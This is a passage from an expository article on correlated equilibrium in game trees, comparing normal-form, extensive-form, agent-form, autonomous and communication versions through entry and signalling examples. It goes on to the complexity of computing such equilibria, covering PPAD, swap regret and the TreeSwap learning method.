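The result also depends on allowing the mediator to err. Gerardi and Myerson, in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*, define a separate concept in which the mediator makes no mistakes, and show that some communication equilibria cannot be implemented as sequential equilibria when certain combinations of the players' private information have probability zero. This problem arises only when a player can be sure that someone has disobeyed. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that otherwise every Nash equilibrium outcome of the game with communication is also a sequential equilibrium outcome. In the market game, a player 2 who has heard Fight and sees entry can be sure that player 1 disobeyed.

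### Allowing for mistakes in the normal form

The refinements closest to the NFCE keep its silent mediator and require that obeying would still be best if things occasionally went wrong, but they differ in what they assume can go wrong.

Myerson's *Acceptable and predominant correlated equilibria* (1986) lets every player slip to any available plan with a tiny probability. The slips can be correlated, but slips by more players must be much rarer than slips by fewer. For some small ε, if *D* is a group of players and *i* is a player outside it, the probability that *i* slips along with *D* is at most ε/(1 − ε) times the probability that only *D* slips. An equilibrium is acceptable if it is the limit, as ε goes to zero, of arrangements in which players who have not slipped do best by obeying. Kline and colleagues report that in two-player games, the acceptable correlated equilibria are exactly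 those that never recommend a weakly dominated plan.

Dhillon and Mertens (1992; journal version 1996), in *Perfect correlated equilibria*, instead apply Selten's perfect equilibrium to the game enlarged by the mediator's messages. Players make independent mistakes after each message, and their behaviour must be the limit of equilibria in which mistakes become ever less likely. The canonical representation then fails, because replacing the messages with recommended plans may destroy the equilibrium. Two messages that lead to the same plan can still lead to different mistakes, and merging the messages removes that difference.

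Kline and colleagues perturb the mediator's distribution instead. A distribution μ is a correlated perfect equilibrium if it is the limit of a sequence of distributions that each give every joint plan positive probability, and if every plan the mediator recommends with positive probability under μ satisfies its incentive constraints throughout the sequence. In the market game, every distribution in the sequence gives (In, Fight) positive probability. Player 2 then gains by switching to Accommodate when told to play Fight, so the mediator never recommends Fight in a correlated perfect equilibrium.

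A game from Dhillon and Mertens shows how much these definitions can differ. Each player chooses *x*, *y* or *z*. If either chooses *x*, both get 0. Otherwise, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −2 if their choices match, and player 1 gets −2 and player 2 gets 1 if they don't. Every correlated equilibrium of this game is acceptable. But if slips are independent and the mediator can send only recommended plans, the only perfect equilibrium is for both players to choose *x*.

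Correlated perfection gives an intermediate answer. The mediator can recommend *x* to player 1 and toss a coin to decide whether to recommend *y* or *z* to player 2, or do the same with the roles reversed. Each arrangement is a correlated perfect equilibrium, but an equal mixture of the two is not. In the mixture, each player sometimes receives *y* or *z*, so the obedience constraints for these recommendations must hold all along the sequence of perturbed distributions. Each player can guarantee 0 with *x*, so obeying *y* and *z* must give each at least 0 on average. But the perturbed distributions sometimes make both players choose from *y* and *z*, and their payoffs then total −1. At least one player must therefore gain by disobeying. The set of correlated perfect equilibria is a finite union of convex sets but, as this example shows, need not be convex itself.

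None of these definitions guarantees sensible moves everywhere in the tree when applied to the normal form. In the entry game, "Out, and X after In" and "Out, and Y after In" are identical rows, so small mistakes in the choice of whole plans can never make one better than the other. But a player 1 who had entered by accident might care a great deal about the difference. Marchesi and Gatti (2020), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, therefore let players make mistakes separately at each information set, in a version where the mediator reveals recommendations during play. In their example, player 1 never makes the opening move *b*, but the mediator must still recommend good moves for both players after it. These include moves that player 1's own plan rules out, so reduced plans are no longer enough. Marchesi and Gatti left a similar treatment of the NFCE to future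 work.

### The case for leaving the definition alone

The unrefined definition depends only on the reduced normal form, so redrawing a tree without changing that table cannot change the possible equilibrium payoffs. In the market game, player 2 could instead write down Fight or Accommodate without seeing player 1's move. The table and the set of NFCEs would stay the same, but the redrawn tree would have no subgame after entry, because player 2's information set would also contain the node after Out. Subgame perfection therefore rules out (Out, Fight) only in the original tree.

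Kline and colleagues consider it desirable that a solution concept not depend on how a game is represented. They show that adding or removing plans with identical payoffs does not affect correlated perfection, but can affect the version of Dhillon and Mertens's concept that uses only recommended plans. Full plans that differ only in ruled-out moves have identical payoffs, so the choice between full and reduced plans can matter for that version.

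This defence does not rescue the empty threat, because acceptability and correlated perfection also work from the table and rule out Fight in both drawings. A firm that commits itself in advance also differs from one that sees a rival enter and can reconsider. (Out, Fight) is easiest to believe when player 2 has handed the plan to an agent or a machine that will carry it out regardless.

A stronger argument for the plain definition is that it doesn't require specifying which mistakes players consider possible, a choice that can change the prediction substantially. In a three-player game of Myerson's, the only acceptable equilibrium has payoffs of 1, 1 and 2. Kline and colleagues show that another outcome, with payoffs of 3, 3 and 1, is correlated perfect. It qualifies because a single error by the mediator could affect several players at once, making some joint mistakes more likely than individual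 ones. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the recommendations reach the players, which is not specified in the game.

Every refinement that keeps the silent mediator selects from the set of NFCEs, so it cannot produce an outcome that no NFCE produces. This limit can be loose. In the market game, NFCEs allow every probability of entry from 0 to 1, whereas ruling out Fight leaves only certain entry. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* notes that people do not often play either Nash or subgame-perfect equilibria in practice, so neither the full set of NFCEs nor a refined set is a safe guide to what people will do.

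## Revealing the plan at once or move by move

In the entry game, a normal-form mediator tells player 1 to enter and, in the same message, whether to play X or Y afterwards. Player 1 can therefore choose Out whenever the recommended second move implies a lower expected payoff from entering. If the mediator instead says only "In" at first and recommends X or Y after entry, player 1 has to decide whether to enter based on the average payoff over the two cases.

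Suppose Out gives player 1 a payoff of 13.5 in the entry game and the mediator tosses a coin between (X, Y) and (Y, X). If player 1 hears the whole plan at once and it is In-then-Y, following it gives 11, so player 1 chooses Out. Changing the distribution doesn't help, because an NFCE can recommend In-then-Y only if the payoff from Out is at most 13.25. If player 1 first hears only "In", the expected payoff from entering is (17 + 11)/2 = 14, so player 1 enters. By the time the mediator says "Y", Out is no longer available, and player 1 obeys because obeying gives 11 and deviating gives 2. When the plan is revealed move by move, the coin toss therefore works for any Out payoff *w* up to 14.

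### Myerson's entry example

Forges and Ray use a similar game from a 1986 article by Roger Myerson. Player 1 chooses In or Out. Out gives both players 3. After In, the players move simultaneously in a battle of the sexes, where both want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing so.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Out | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| In, then Top | (0, 0) | (2, 7) |
| In, then Bottom | (7, 2) | (0, 0) |

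In-then-Top gives player 1 at most 2, while Out always gives 3. A player 1 who hears In-then-Top therefore gains at least 1 by leaving, so

$$R_1(\text{In-then-Top},\text{Out})\ge\mu_1(\text{In-then-Top}).$$

The incentive constraint requires the left side to be at most zero, so the mediator never recommends In-then-Top in an NFCE. This rules out the only cell that gives player 2 more than 3, so player 2's expected payoff is at most 3 in any NFCE.

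Player 2's constraints also rule out In-then-Bottom with Right. Without In-then-Top, if player 2 hears "Right", switching to Left loses nothing when player 1 stays out and gains 2 when player 1 enters. This leaves only the outcomes (3, 3) and (7, 2), which the mediator can mix in any proportion by drawing either Out with Right or In-then-Bottom with Left.

Now suppose someone tosses a fair coin after player 1 enters, and both players see the result. They play Top and Right after heads, and Bottom and Left after tails. Each pair is a Nash equilibrium of the second stage, so neither player gains by ignoring the coin. Entering gives player 1 an average of (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5, which is more than 3, and player 2 also gets an average of 4.5.

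If player 1 saw the coin before deciding whether to enter, player 1 would stay out after heads and enter after tails. Player 1 would then average (3 + 7)/2 = 5 and player 2 would average (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, so early disclosure benefits player 1 at player 2's expense.

A biased coin can give player 2 an even higher expected payoff. If it selects Top and Right with probability 4/5, player 1 expects 2 × 4/5 + 7 × 1/5 = 3 from entering, just enough to be willing to enter, and player 2 expects 6. No equilibrium gives player 2 more than 6, because player 1 can always secure 3 by leaving and the two payoffs never add up to more than 9.

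### A signal that works like a password

Delaying the news is enough in Myerson's example. In a signalling game from von Stengel and Forges, the mediator has to keep part of a player's plan from that player for good. The tree has the same shape as the one with the job applicant and the cover letter. Chance makes a student good or bad with equal probability, and the student knows which. The student sends a professor one of two costless signals, X or Y. The professor sees the signal but not the student's type, and accepts or rejects the student. The signal itself does not affect the payoffs, which are as follows, with the student's first:

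| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Good student | (4, 10) | (0, 6) |
| Bad student | (6, 0) | (0, 6) |

Both types want the professor to accept them. A professor who learns nothing from the signal expects 5 from accepting and 6 from rejecting, and so rejects.

Every NFCE of this game gives the student 0 and the professor 6. To see why, write XY for the student's plan of sending X if good and Y if bad. Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities, given that the student has heard XY, that the professor's plan accepts X and accepts Y. Obeying gives the student 4*x*/2 + 6*y*/2 = 2*x* + 3*y*. The plan XX would give 5*x* and YY would give 5*y*, so the incentive constraints are

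$$2x+3y\ge 5x,\qquad 2x+3y\ge 5y.$$

The first simplifies to *y* ≥ *x* and the second to *x* ≥ *y*, so the two probabilities are equal. The same holds for YX. Under XX and YY, both types send the same signal, so their chances are equal. So a good student and a bad one are equally likely to get in, whatever the student hears.

Let *a* be this common probability, averaged over the mediator's recommendations. The professor's expected payoff is 6(1 − *a*) + 5*a* = 6 − *a*. Rejecting everyone guarantees the professor 6, and the professor's incentive constraints, added together, imply that switching to this plan is not profitable. So *a* must be zero, the professor never accepts anyone, and the payoffs are (0, 6). Adding more signals would not change the argument.

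A mediator who gives the student advice only for the type the student actually has can do better:

1. Before play, the mediator picks X or Y as a password, with equal probability.
2. The plan for a good student is to send the password.
3. The plan for a bad student is to send a signal chosen by a separate fair coin.
4. The professor's plan is to accept the password and reject the other signal.

A good student gets 4 by obeying and would get 0 by sending the other signal. The signal recommended to a bad student carries no information about the password, so either signal works half the time and the student does equally well by obeying or disobeying.

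When the mediator tells the professor to accept, the student is good with probability 2/3, because good students always send the password and bad ones send it half the time. The professor then expects 10 × 2/3, or about 6.67, from accepting and 6 from rejecting. When the mediator says to reject, the student is certainly bad. Everyone therefore obeys the mediator. The student's expected payoff is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 and the professor's is (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5.

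With *M* signals instead of two, a bad student guesses the password with probability 1/*M*. The expected payoffs become

$$\Bigl(2+\frac{3}{M},\;8-\frac{3}{M}\Bigr).$$

As *M* grows, they approach (2, 8), which is what the players would get if the professor could tell good students from bad ones.

This arrangement is the best possible for the professor. If the professor accepts good students with probability $a_G$ and bad ones with probability $a_B$, the professor's expected payoff is $6+2a_G-3a_B$. A bad student who chose a signal at random would be accepted with probability at least $a_G/M$, so $a_B$ must be at least $a_G/M$ in equilibrium. The professor therefore gets at most $6+(2-3/M)a_G$, and setting $a_G=1$ gives the figure above. The student can do a little better than 3.5. With two signals, the mediator could give bad students the password two-thirds of the time, which would make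 the professor indifferent about accepting it and give payoffs of (4, 6).

A student who heard a whole plan, such as "X if good, Y if bad", would know the password whether good or bad. Bad students would always use it, so the professor would stop accepting it. Unlike in Myerson's example, early disclosure hurts both players here.

### The extensive-form definition

Both schemes are extensive-form correlated equilibria (EFCE). *Computationally efficient coordination in game trees* (Forges and von Stengel, 2002) introduced this concept, with signals that players receive "locally" at their information sets. The mediator draws a joint plan before play, as in an NFCE, but reveals each move only at the information set where it applies. A player who disobeys receives no further advice.

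If the mediator uses reduced plans, this silence adds no penalty. Suppose a player is told *a* at information set *h* and plays something else. Under perfect recall, the player can afterwards reach only information sets that *a* would have made unreachable. The reduced plan has no moves for these, so the mediator has no recommendation to withhold.

The equilibrium condition can be built from the quantities $R_i(s_i,s_i')$, the expected gains from playing $s_i'$ whenever the mediator has drawn $s_i$. A player *i* who has obeyed so far, reaches *h* and is told to play *a* cannot distinguish between the plans that lead to *h* and choose *a* there. Perfect recall implies this because reaching *h* fixes *i*'s earlier moves, and those moves were the earlier recommendations. If player *i* stops obeying, the new moves must therefore be the same for all of these plans.

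Choose some such set of new moves for *h* and for *i*'s later information sets. For each plan $s_i$ in the group, let $d(s_i)$ be the plan that makes the new moves at those information sets and agrees with $s_i$ everywhere else. The distribution is an EFCE if

$$\sum_{\substack{s_i\text{ leads to }h\\ \text{and chooses }a}}R_i(s_i,d(s_i))\le 0$$

for every player *i*, every information set *h*, every move *a* at *h* and every choice of new moves.

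In an NFCE, no term in this sum is positive, so every NFCE is also an EFCE. The converse fails because a negative term can offset a positive one. In Myerson's example with the fair coin, let *h* be the root, *a* be In and the new move be Out. The plan In-then-Top contributes (3 − 2)/2 = 1/2 and In-then-Bottom contributes (3 − 7)/2 = −2. The total is −3/2, so the EFCE constraint holds, but the first term is positive, so the NFCE constraint for that plan fails.

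The same mechanism, in a stronger form, separates coarse correlated equilibrium from the full definition. The coarse test sums the gains over all of a player's plans, while the EFCE test sums them only over plans the player cannot yet tell apart. If each player has just one information set, the move recommended there is the whole plan, so the EFCE and the NFCE coincide.

### A separate agent for each information set

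In an EFCE, a player who has disobeyed once can also change every later move. The agent-form correlated equilibrium, which Cheval and colleagues trace to a 1993 article by Forges, rules this out by assigning each information set to a separate agent. All of a player's agents receive that player's payoff, but each controls only one move and assumes the others obey. The mediator again gives each recommendation when play reaches the information set, and continues to do so after an agent disobeys, because the agent who moves next has not disobeyed.

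A game with one player shows that an agent-form correlated equilibrium need not be an EFCE. The player chooses Out or In and, after In, chooses Out or In again. The payoff is 1 if the player chooses In twice and 0 otherwise. In the agent form, a separate agent makes each choice. Suppose the mediator recommends Out at both points. If the first agent switches to In, the second will still choose Out, so the payoff remains 0. The second agent's choice has no effect, because play never reaches it. Neither agent can gain by deviating alone, so this is an agent-form correlated equilibrium. It is not an EFCE, because a single player who controls both moves would choose In twice and get 1.

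In games such as the signalling game, where no player moves more than once on any path through the tree, a player has no later moves to change, so the two concepts impose the same constraints.

### Devices that speak at every stage

Forges's autonomous correlated equilibrium (1986) also lets information arrive during play. It applies to multistage games, in which every stage begins with a chance move, after which the players receive some information about what has happened and choose actions simultaneously. An autonomous device sends each player a private output at the start of every stage. The outputs can depend on earlier outputs but not on anything the players do or know.

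As Forges and Ray explain, one can again replace arbitrary outputs with recommendations. Each recommendation is now a rule for the coming stage that gives an action for every history the player might have observed. A mediator is also optional, since the same equilibria arise if the players observe outside events during the game and learn more about the state of the world at each stage. In Myerson's example, the coin tossed after entry is an autonomous device.

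Such a device does not help in the signalling game. It has no information about the student's type, so its output is the same whether the student is good or bad. A bad student can therefore work out which signal a good one would send and copy it. The earlier inequalities apply after each output, and the payoffs are again (0, 6).

The EFCE can reproduce any autonomous equilibrium of a multistage game. The mediator draws all the outputs in advance, which is possible because they do not depend on play, and works out the resulting plans. It then tells each player only the move for the history that player has observed, instead of the whole rule. Obedience remains optimal because players have less information than in the autonomous equilibrium.

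The term "extensive form correlated equilibrium" can cause confusion because its meaning has changed. *Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* uses it for payoffs that players achieve with an autonomous device. Forges and Ray note that it acquired its present meaning with von Stengel and Forges's 2008 article.

### A mediator who also listens

In a communication equilibrium, players can report new information at each stage of a multistage game, and the mediator recommends actions based on all the reports so far. By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider arrangements in which it is optimal for players to report honestly and follow the recommendations. *Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* connects this concept to the autonomous one through a family of devices that send messages at every stage but accept them only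 before each of the first *r* stages. When *r* = 0, the device accepts no messages and is therefore autonomous.

In a communication equilibrium, the mediator can pass information between players. Suppose player 1 sees a coin toss that player 2 has to guess, both get 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise, and player 1 has no action that could reveal the result. In an EFCE, player 2 is right only half the time. In a communication equilibrium, player 1 has no reason to lie and tells the mediator the result, the mediator tells player 2, and both get 1.

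The bad student in the signalling game does have a reason to lie. A bad student can get in as often as a good one by claiming to be good and following the resulting advice, and a good student can imitate a bad one in the same way. Both types must therefore get in equally often, and the professor's payoff is again 6 − *a*, so *a* must be zero. A communication equilibrium cannot give more than (0, 6), even though its mediator seems more powerful than the one in an EFCE. So neither concept includes all the outcomes of the other.

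This is because an EFCE mediator always knows which information set a player has reached. Zhang and Sandholm (2022) make this explicit in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*. They start with a "full-certification equilibrium", in which players can withhold their information from the mediator but cannot lie about it. The EFCE results if the mediator forgets everything it has learned from the other players when it talks to one player.

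In the signalling game, a mediator with memory could let good students prove their type and then advise the professor to accept only them. Bad students would gain nothing by staying silent. The payoffs would be (2, 8), the limit that the password scheme approaches as the number of signals grows. The password gives part of this benefit without directly telling the professor anything about the student.

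Other mediators know even more. *Characterization of correlated equilibria in stochastic games* (2001) defines a general communication device whose signals can depend on past play as well as on messages. Forges and Ray describe the Bayes correlated equilibrium of Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, in which an omniscient mediator knows the state without asking anyone. This mediator could also produce (2, 8) in the signalling game.

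The table compares the five main concepts. The last two columns give the highest expected payoffs for player 2 in Myerson's example and for the professor with two signals.

| Concept | What the mediator knows about the play | When the mediator speaks | Player 2 | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCE | Nothing | Once, before play | 3 | 6 |
| Autonomous | Nothing beyond the current stage number | At the start of every stage | 6 | 6 |
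| EFCE | The current player's information set | At each information set, until the player disobeys | 6 | 6.5 |
| Agent-form | The current player's information set | At each information set, even after disobedience | 6 | 6.5 |
| Communication | Whatever the players report, truthfully or not | After the reports at each stage | 6 | 6 |

### Which equilibria include which

Cheval and colleagues set out how the versions for general game trees are related. Two more coarse versions appear in their scheme. In an extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide at each information set whether to accept the recommendation there before they see it. The agent-form coarse version applies the same idea to one agent at a time. In terms of the outcomes each allows, the relationships are

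$$\text{Nash}\subset\text{NFCE}\subset\text{EFCE}\subset\text{extensive-form coarse}\subset\text{normal-form coarse},$$

$$\text{EFCE}\subset\text{agent-form}\subset\text{agent-form coarse}.$$

The extensive-form coarse equilibria are also contained in the agent-form coarse ones.

A Nash equilibrium is an NFCE whose recommendations are independent. From the NFCE onward, each step along the first chain takes away information or opportunities that a player could use to disobey. In an EFCE, the player can't see recommendations for later moves. In the extensive-form coarse version, the player must also decide whether to obey before seeing the current recommendation. In the normal-form coarse version, the player must make that decision once, before play begins.

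The last restriction can matter a great deal. One of Zhang and Sandholm's test games is a version of Battleship on a two-by-two grid, where each player has one small ship and two shots. Players value their own ships more than their opponent's, so sinking a ship lowers the total payoff. The highest total payoff is 0 in a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium, but −0.525 in both an extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium and an EFCE.

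The step from EFCE to agent-form needs a little care because the agent-form mediator keeps giving advice after a player disobeys. If that advice revealed something about the other players' plans, it could make disobedience more attractive. The mediator can avoid this by using a fixed rule to choose the moves at information sets that the player's own plan rules out, so that these moves reveal nothing. Any deviation available to an agent was then already available to the player in the EFCE.

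The sets of agent-form and normal-form coarse equilibria are not nested. An earlier article claimed that every normal-form coarse equilibrium is an agent-form one, but Cheval and colleagues give a counterexample. In their game, two players simultaneously choose *d*, *s* or *l*. If either chooses *d*, both get 2. Otherwise, both get 0 if their choices match, and if they differ, the player who chose *s* gets 5 and the other gets 1.

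Suppose the mediator draws (*s*, *l*) or (*l*, *s*) with equal probability. A player who commits in advance to obeying expects (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Always choosing *s* would give 2.5, *d* 2 and *l* 0.5, so both players commit and the distribution passes the normal-form coarse test. It fails the agent-form test because a player who is told to play *l* gets 1 by obeying and 2 by choosing *d*.

The one-player game shows that the inclusion fails in the other direction too. Recommending Out twice passes the agent-form test, but a player who could reject the recommendations before play would enter twice and get 1 instead of 0. The agent-form test doesn't consider this deviation because it lets a player change only one move at a time. The coarse version lets the player change every move, but only by deciding to do so before seeing any recommendation.

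### Choosing between the concepts

The mediator has the least to do in an NFCE, which needs only one round of messages and no contact with the players once play begins. The NFCE suits games in which nothing outside the rules can happen after the first move. But Forges and Ray point out that it may be hard to stop players from privately observing outside events during a game. In Myerson's example, the players can reach an outcome that no NFCE produces if one of them has a coin to toss during play. An analyst who uses the NFCE to predict what players could achieve by coordinating therefore assumes that no such coin is available.

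The autonomous version is the more natural one when it is available. Aumann's original concept is so general because the source of correlation can be anything outside the game and needs no information about it, and the autonomous version keeps this feature. Its main limitation is that it requires a game with stages, and many game trees have no clock that all the players can see.

The EFCE works for any tree with perfect recall, but its justification is less clear. Forges, one of the two people who proposed it, writes with Ray that, to the best of their knowledge, it "still lacks firm foundations". They contrast this with its remarkable properties in computation and learning. Zhang and Sandholm say that the EFCE was defined mainly for computational reasons, as a more tractable relaxation of the NFCE.

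In the signalling game, for example, someone has to make sure that a bad student receives only the advice for bad students. If the mediator does this by checking the student's type, it is odd that the mediator cannot tell the professor, who would benefit from knowing it. If the mediator takes the student's word, bad students will claim to be good to get the password. The EFCE therefore needs a mediator who can verify what players know but will not use that information to advise anyone else.

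An arrangement that fits this description could have the advice written in advance on the walls of two rooms, one that only good students enter and one that only bad students enter, with nobody recording who went where. A confidentiality rule could have the same effect. These are special circumstances, though, so anyone applying the EFCE should specify what arrangement serves this purpose. Myerson's example requires less, because both players know that player 1 has entered and the mediator has no private information to protect.

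Learning may provide a different foundation. *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* gives a procedure that lets players approach the set of EFCEs without a mediator, by repeating a game and adjusting their own behaviour. A player's trigger regret for an action *a* at an information set *h* is how much more they would have earned by following the best fixed alternative from *h* onwards in every round where their plan led to *h* and chose *a* there. If no player's average trigger regret exceeds ε, the joint plans they have used, weighted by frequency, form a distribution from which no player could gain more than ε by an EFCE-type deviation.

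This learning result explains how EFCE behaviour could arise without anyone who verifies types or keeps secrets. But it depends on how the players review past rounds. If they grouped the rounds by their entire plan instead of by one move at *h*, they would notice more missed opportunities, and eliminating those would lead them to an NFCE. The result therefore supports the EFCE for players who review their decisions one information set at a time, which is plausible when there are too many plans to track separately.

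The agent-form version makes sense when different people act at a player's information sets and cannot coordinate a change, as when employees in separate offices decide for one firm. For a single decision maker, it permits absurd results like staying out of the one-player game. Analysts who use it for such a player accept a larger set of equilibria for convenience.

Zhang and Sandholm recommend communication or certification equilibria for a real mediator who talks to the players. A marketplace that helps two parties agree on a price, or a ridesharing company that directs drivers who can ignore its suggestions, will remember what it hears and use it. Zhang and Sandholm argue that many of the applications usually used to motivate correlated equilibrium involve such a mediator. They also construct a game in which every normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium gives each of two players exactly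 1/2, while a mediator who learns the relevant facts and passes them on selectively can give each 3/4. Every EFCE is also a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium, so a mediator without memory can't match this.

Whether players can lie then becomes the main question. A ridesharing company can see where a driver's car is but not how tired the driver is, so certification is a reasonable assumption for location but not for tiredness. In the signalling game, the payoffs are (2, 8) if reports are certified and (0, 6) if the student can lie. A transcript from the student's university would give the professor a higher payoff than any password scheme, but the student would get only 2, compared with 3.5 from the password with two signals.

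The choice of concept does not always affect the result. *Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* finds that several of these extensions give the same payoffs in the repeated games it studies. In the entry game with *w* = 10, the timing of the second recommendation does not matter because player 1 gets at least 11 after entering and obeying, whatever the mediator says next. Disclosing advice later can expand what players achieve only if knowing some of it earlier would change what they do.

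## Finding one equilibrium when the plans are too many to list

A computer that can read the whole table of a game can find an NFCE by linear programming in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Computer scientists treat polynomial time as the standard for a fast method.

But the input is usually a tree, not a table. In the game with 20 private signals, the tree has 1,600 end points, while the linear program has about 1.1 trillion unknowns and 2.2 trillion incentive constraints. A method that is fast relative to the size of the table therefore takes time exponential in the size of the tree.

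### Many players or many plans

A fast method can exist even when the number of joint plans is huge. Suppose 40 players each choose between two moves, and each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours, so a short description covers all the payoffs. There are 2<sup>40</sup> joint plans, as in the game with 20 signals, but only 80 incentive constraints, one for each move the mediator might recommend to each player.

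Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method works for games like this. In the auxiliary game between the mediator and the adversary, the adversary's mixture of proposals now consists of 80 numbers, and the method combines only a polynomial number of the mediator's replies.

*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for this method. Expected payoffs must be quick to compute when players draw their plans independently, and the number of plans per player must be polynomial in the length of the game's description. Game trees meet the first condition, because one can multiply the players' probabilities at each end point, but not the second. In the game with 20 signals, the adversary's mixture would contain 2.2 trillion numbers, and the mediator's reply would require a Markov chain with over a million states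 for each player.

### PPAD

Another way to avoid the table is to look for a Nash equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE and behaviour strategies are short to write down. But Nash equilibria are hard to find. The usual theory of hard problems deals with yes-or-no questions, such as whether any timetable avoids all clashes. It does not fit here because Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, so the problem is only to find one.

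Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 for search problems of this kind. Its model problem uses a network of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out. The network may have exponentially many points, but a short program computes the neighbours of any point. We are given a point with an arrow out and none in, and must find another point where a path begins or ends. One must exist, because the network is finite and the path from the starting point cannot loop back on itself. But following that path to its end can take exponentially many steps.

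A problem is in PPAD if it can be translated into this model problem in polynomial time. It is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD can be translated into it in polynomial time, and PPAD-complete if both hold. Chen, Deng and Teng proved in 2009 that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given as a table is PPAD-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them.

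As far as anyone knows, finding a correlated equilibrium of a game written as a table is therefore much easier than finding a Nash equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden asked in 2008 whether this advantage remains when players have exponentially many plans.

### Swap regret

Players can also approach a correlated equilibrium by repeating the game and learning from experience. Suppose that in round *t* a player draws each plan *s* with probability $p_t(s)$ and afterwards sees the payoff $r_t(s)$ that each plan would have earned. The player's average swap regret over *T* rounds is the most that any deviation rule $\phi$ would have added to their average payoff:

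$$\max_{\phi}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s}p_t(s)\,\bigl[r_t(\phi(s))-r_t(s)\bigr].$$

In *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, Peng and Rubinstein (2023) trace swap regret to weather forecasting. If it rains on half of the days for which a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster regrets not having said 50% on those days. External regret is a weaker measure that compares the player's payoff only with that of the best single plan.

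In the entry game with *w* = 13, suppose the players always enter and cycle through (X, Y), (Y, X) and (Y, Y). The mediator drew the same three joint plans with equal probability when *p* was 1/3, so the earlier figures apply. Player 1 averages 14 and could have earned at most 13 by using a single plan in every round, so player 1's external regret is −1. But leaving in the rounds where player 1 played In-then-Y would have gained an average of 1/3 per round, which is player 1's swap regret.

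This link between regret and incentives is general. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that picks one of the *T* rounds at random and then draws each player's plan independently, using that player's probabilities from that round. A deviation rule's expected gain under $\mu$ equals the average in the formula above. If every player's swap regret is at most ε, no rule gains more than ε, so $\mu$ is an ε-approximate NFCE. Similarly, if every player's external regret is low, $\mu$ is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

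The approximate definition has to use deviation rules because, as Peng and Rubinstein point out, checking one incentive constraint at a time is enough for exact equilibria but too weak for approximate ones. If the players in the game with 20 signals pick among all their plans uniformly at random, each plan comes up less than once in a million rounds. With payoffs between 0 and 1, no single constraint can then fail by more than a millionth, however bad most of the plans are. But a player can still gain a lot from a rule that replaces all the plans at once.

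In a game tree, different mixtures of plans can produce the same behaviour. With two signals and moves A and B, a player who plays A half the time after each signal could be mixing AA with BB or AB with BA, and a deviation rule can treat these mixtures differently. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues explain that this has led to several competing definitions of swap regret. The version that leads to NFCEs requires players to draw whole plans.

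### Approximate equilibria from learning

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour's classic 2007 method for keeping swap regret low runs a separate learner for every plan. *Efficient $\Phi$-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that this is of little use when the number of plans is exponential. With *N* plans, the method needs about *N* log *N*/ε² rounds to reduce swap regret to ε, whereas reducing external regret to ε takes only about log *N*/ε² rounds.

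Two teams independently found nearly the same way to remove most of this gap, and both published at a 2024 conference. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, call their version TreeSwap. It turns any method that controls external regret into one that controls swap regret. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that some learner needs *M* rounds to bring its external regret down to ε. TreeSwap stacks *L* copies of this learner:

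1. The top learner revises its suggestion every *M*<sup>*L*−1</sup> rounds, the next one every *M*<sup>*L*−2</sup> rounds, and so on down to the bottom learner, which revises every round.
2. Whenever a learner revises its suggestion, the learners below it start afresh.
3. In each round, the player picks one of the *L* current suggestions at random and follows it.

While a learner's suggestion stays the same, a deviation rule can do no better than replace it with the best fixed plan for those rounds. The learner one level down runs over the same rounds, and its average payoff is within ε of that plan's. Let $A_1,\dots,A_L$ be the average payoffs of the suggestions at each level. Swapping at level *h* then gains at most $A_{h+1}-A_h+\varepsilon$, and swapping at the bottom level gains at most $1-A_L$. The intermediate payoffs cancel when we add these bounds, so the total gain is at most 1 +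 *L*ε. The player follows each level 1/*L* of the time, so swap regret is at most ε + 1/*L* after *M*<sup>*L*</sup> rounds.

The number of plans appears only through *M*, and efficient learners with low external regret already existed for trees. One of them, counterfactual regret minimisation, runs a small learner at each information set. For any fixed ε, both teams can therefore find an ε-approximate NFCE in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Peng and Rubinstein give the running time as a polynomial in the numbers of players and moves, multiplied by

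$$(\Phi\log n)^{O(1/\varepsilon)},$$

where Φ is the number of information sets per player and *n* is the number of moves at each.

The error ε is in the exponent, so halving it roughly squares the bound. In the game with 20 signals, an error of 0.1 requires more than ten levels. With the usual guarantee for external regret, no choice of *L* brings TreeSwap's bound below 10<sup>50</sup> rounds, while the older method's bound is about 1.5 billion. TreeSwap has the smaller bound only when there are vastly more plans. It is important as the first polynomial-time approximation for a fixed error, rather than as a practical method for a game of this size.

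### A limit on learning

A better learner might need a number of rounds polynomial in both the size of the tree and 1/ε. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, rule this out when the payoffs come from an adversary. There are arbitrarily large trees for which no learner can guarantee an expected swap regret below ε within

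$$\exp\bigl(c\cdot\min\{n^{1/14},\,\varepsilon^{-1/6}\}\bigr)$$

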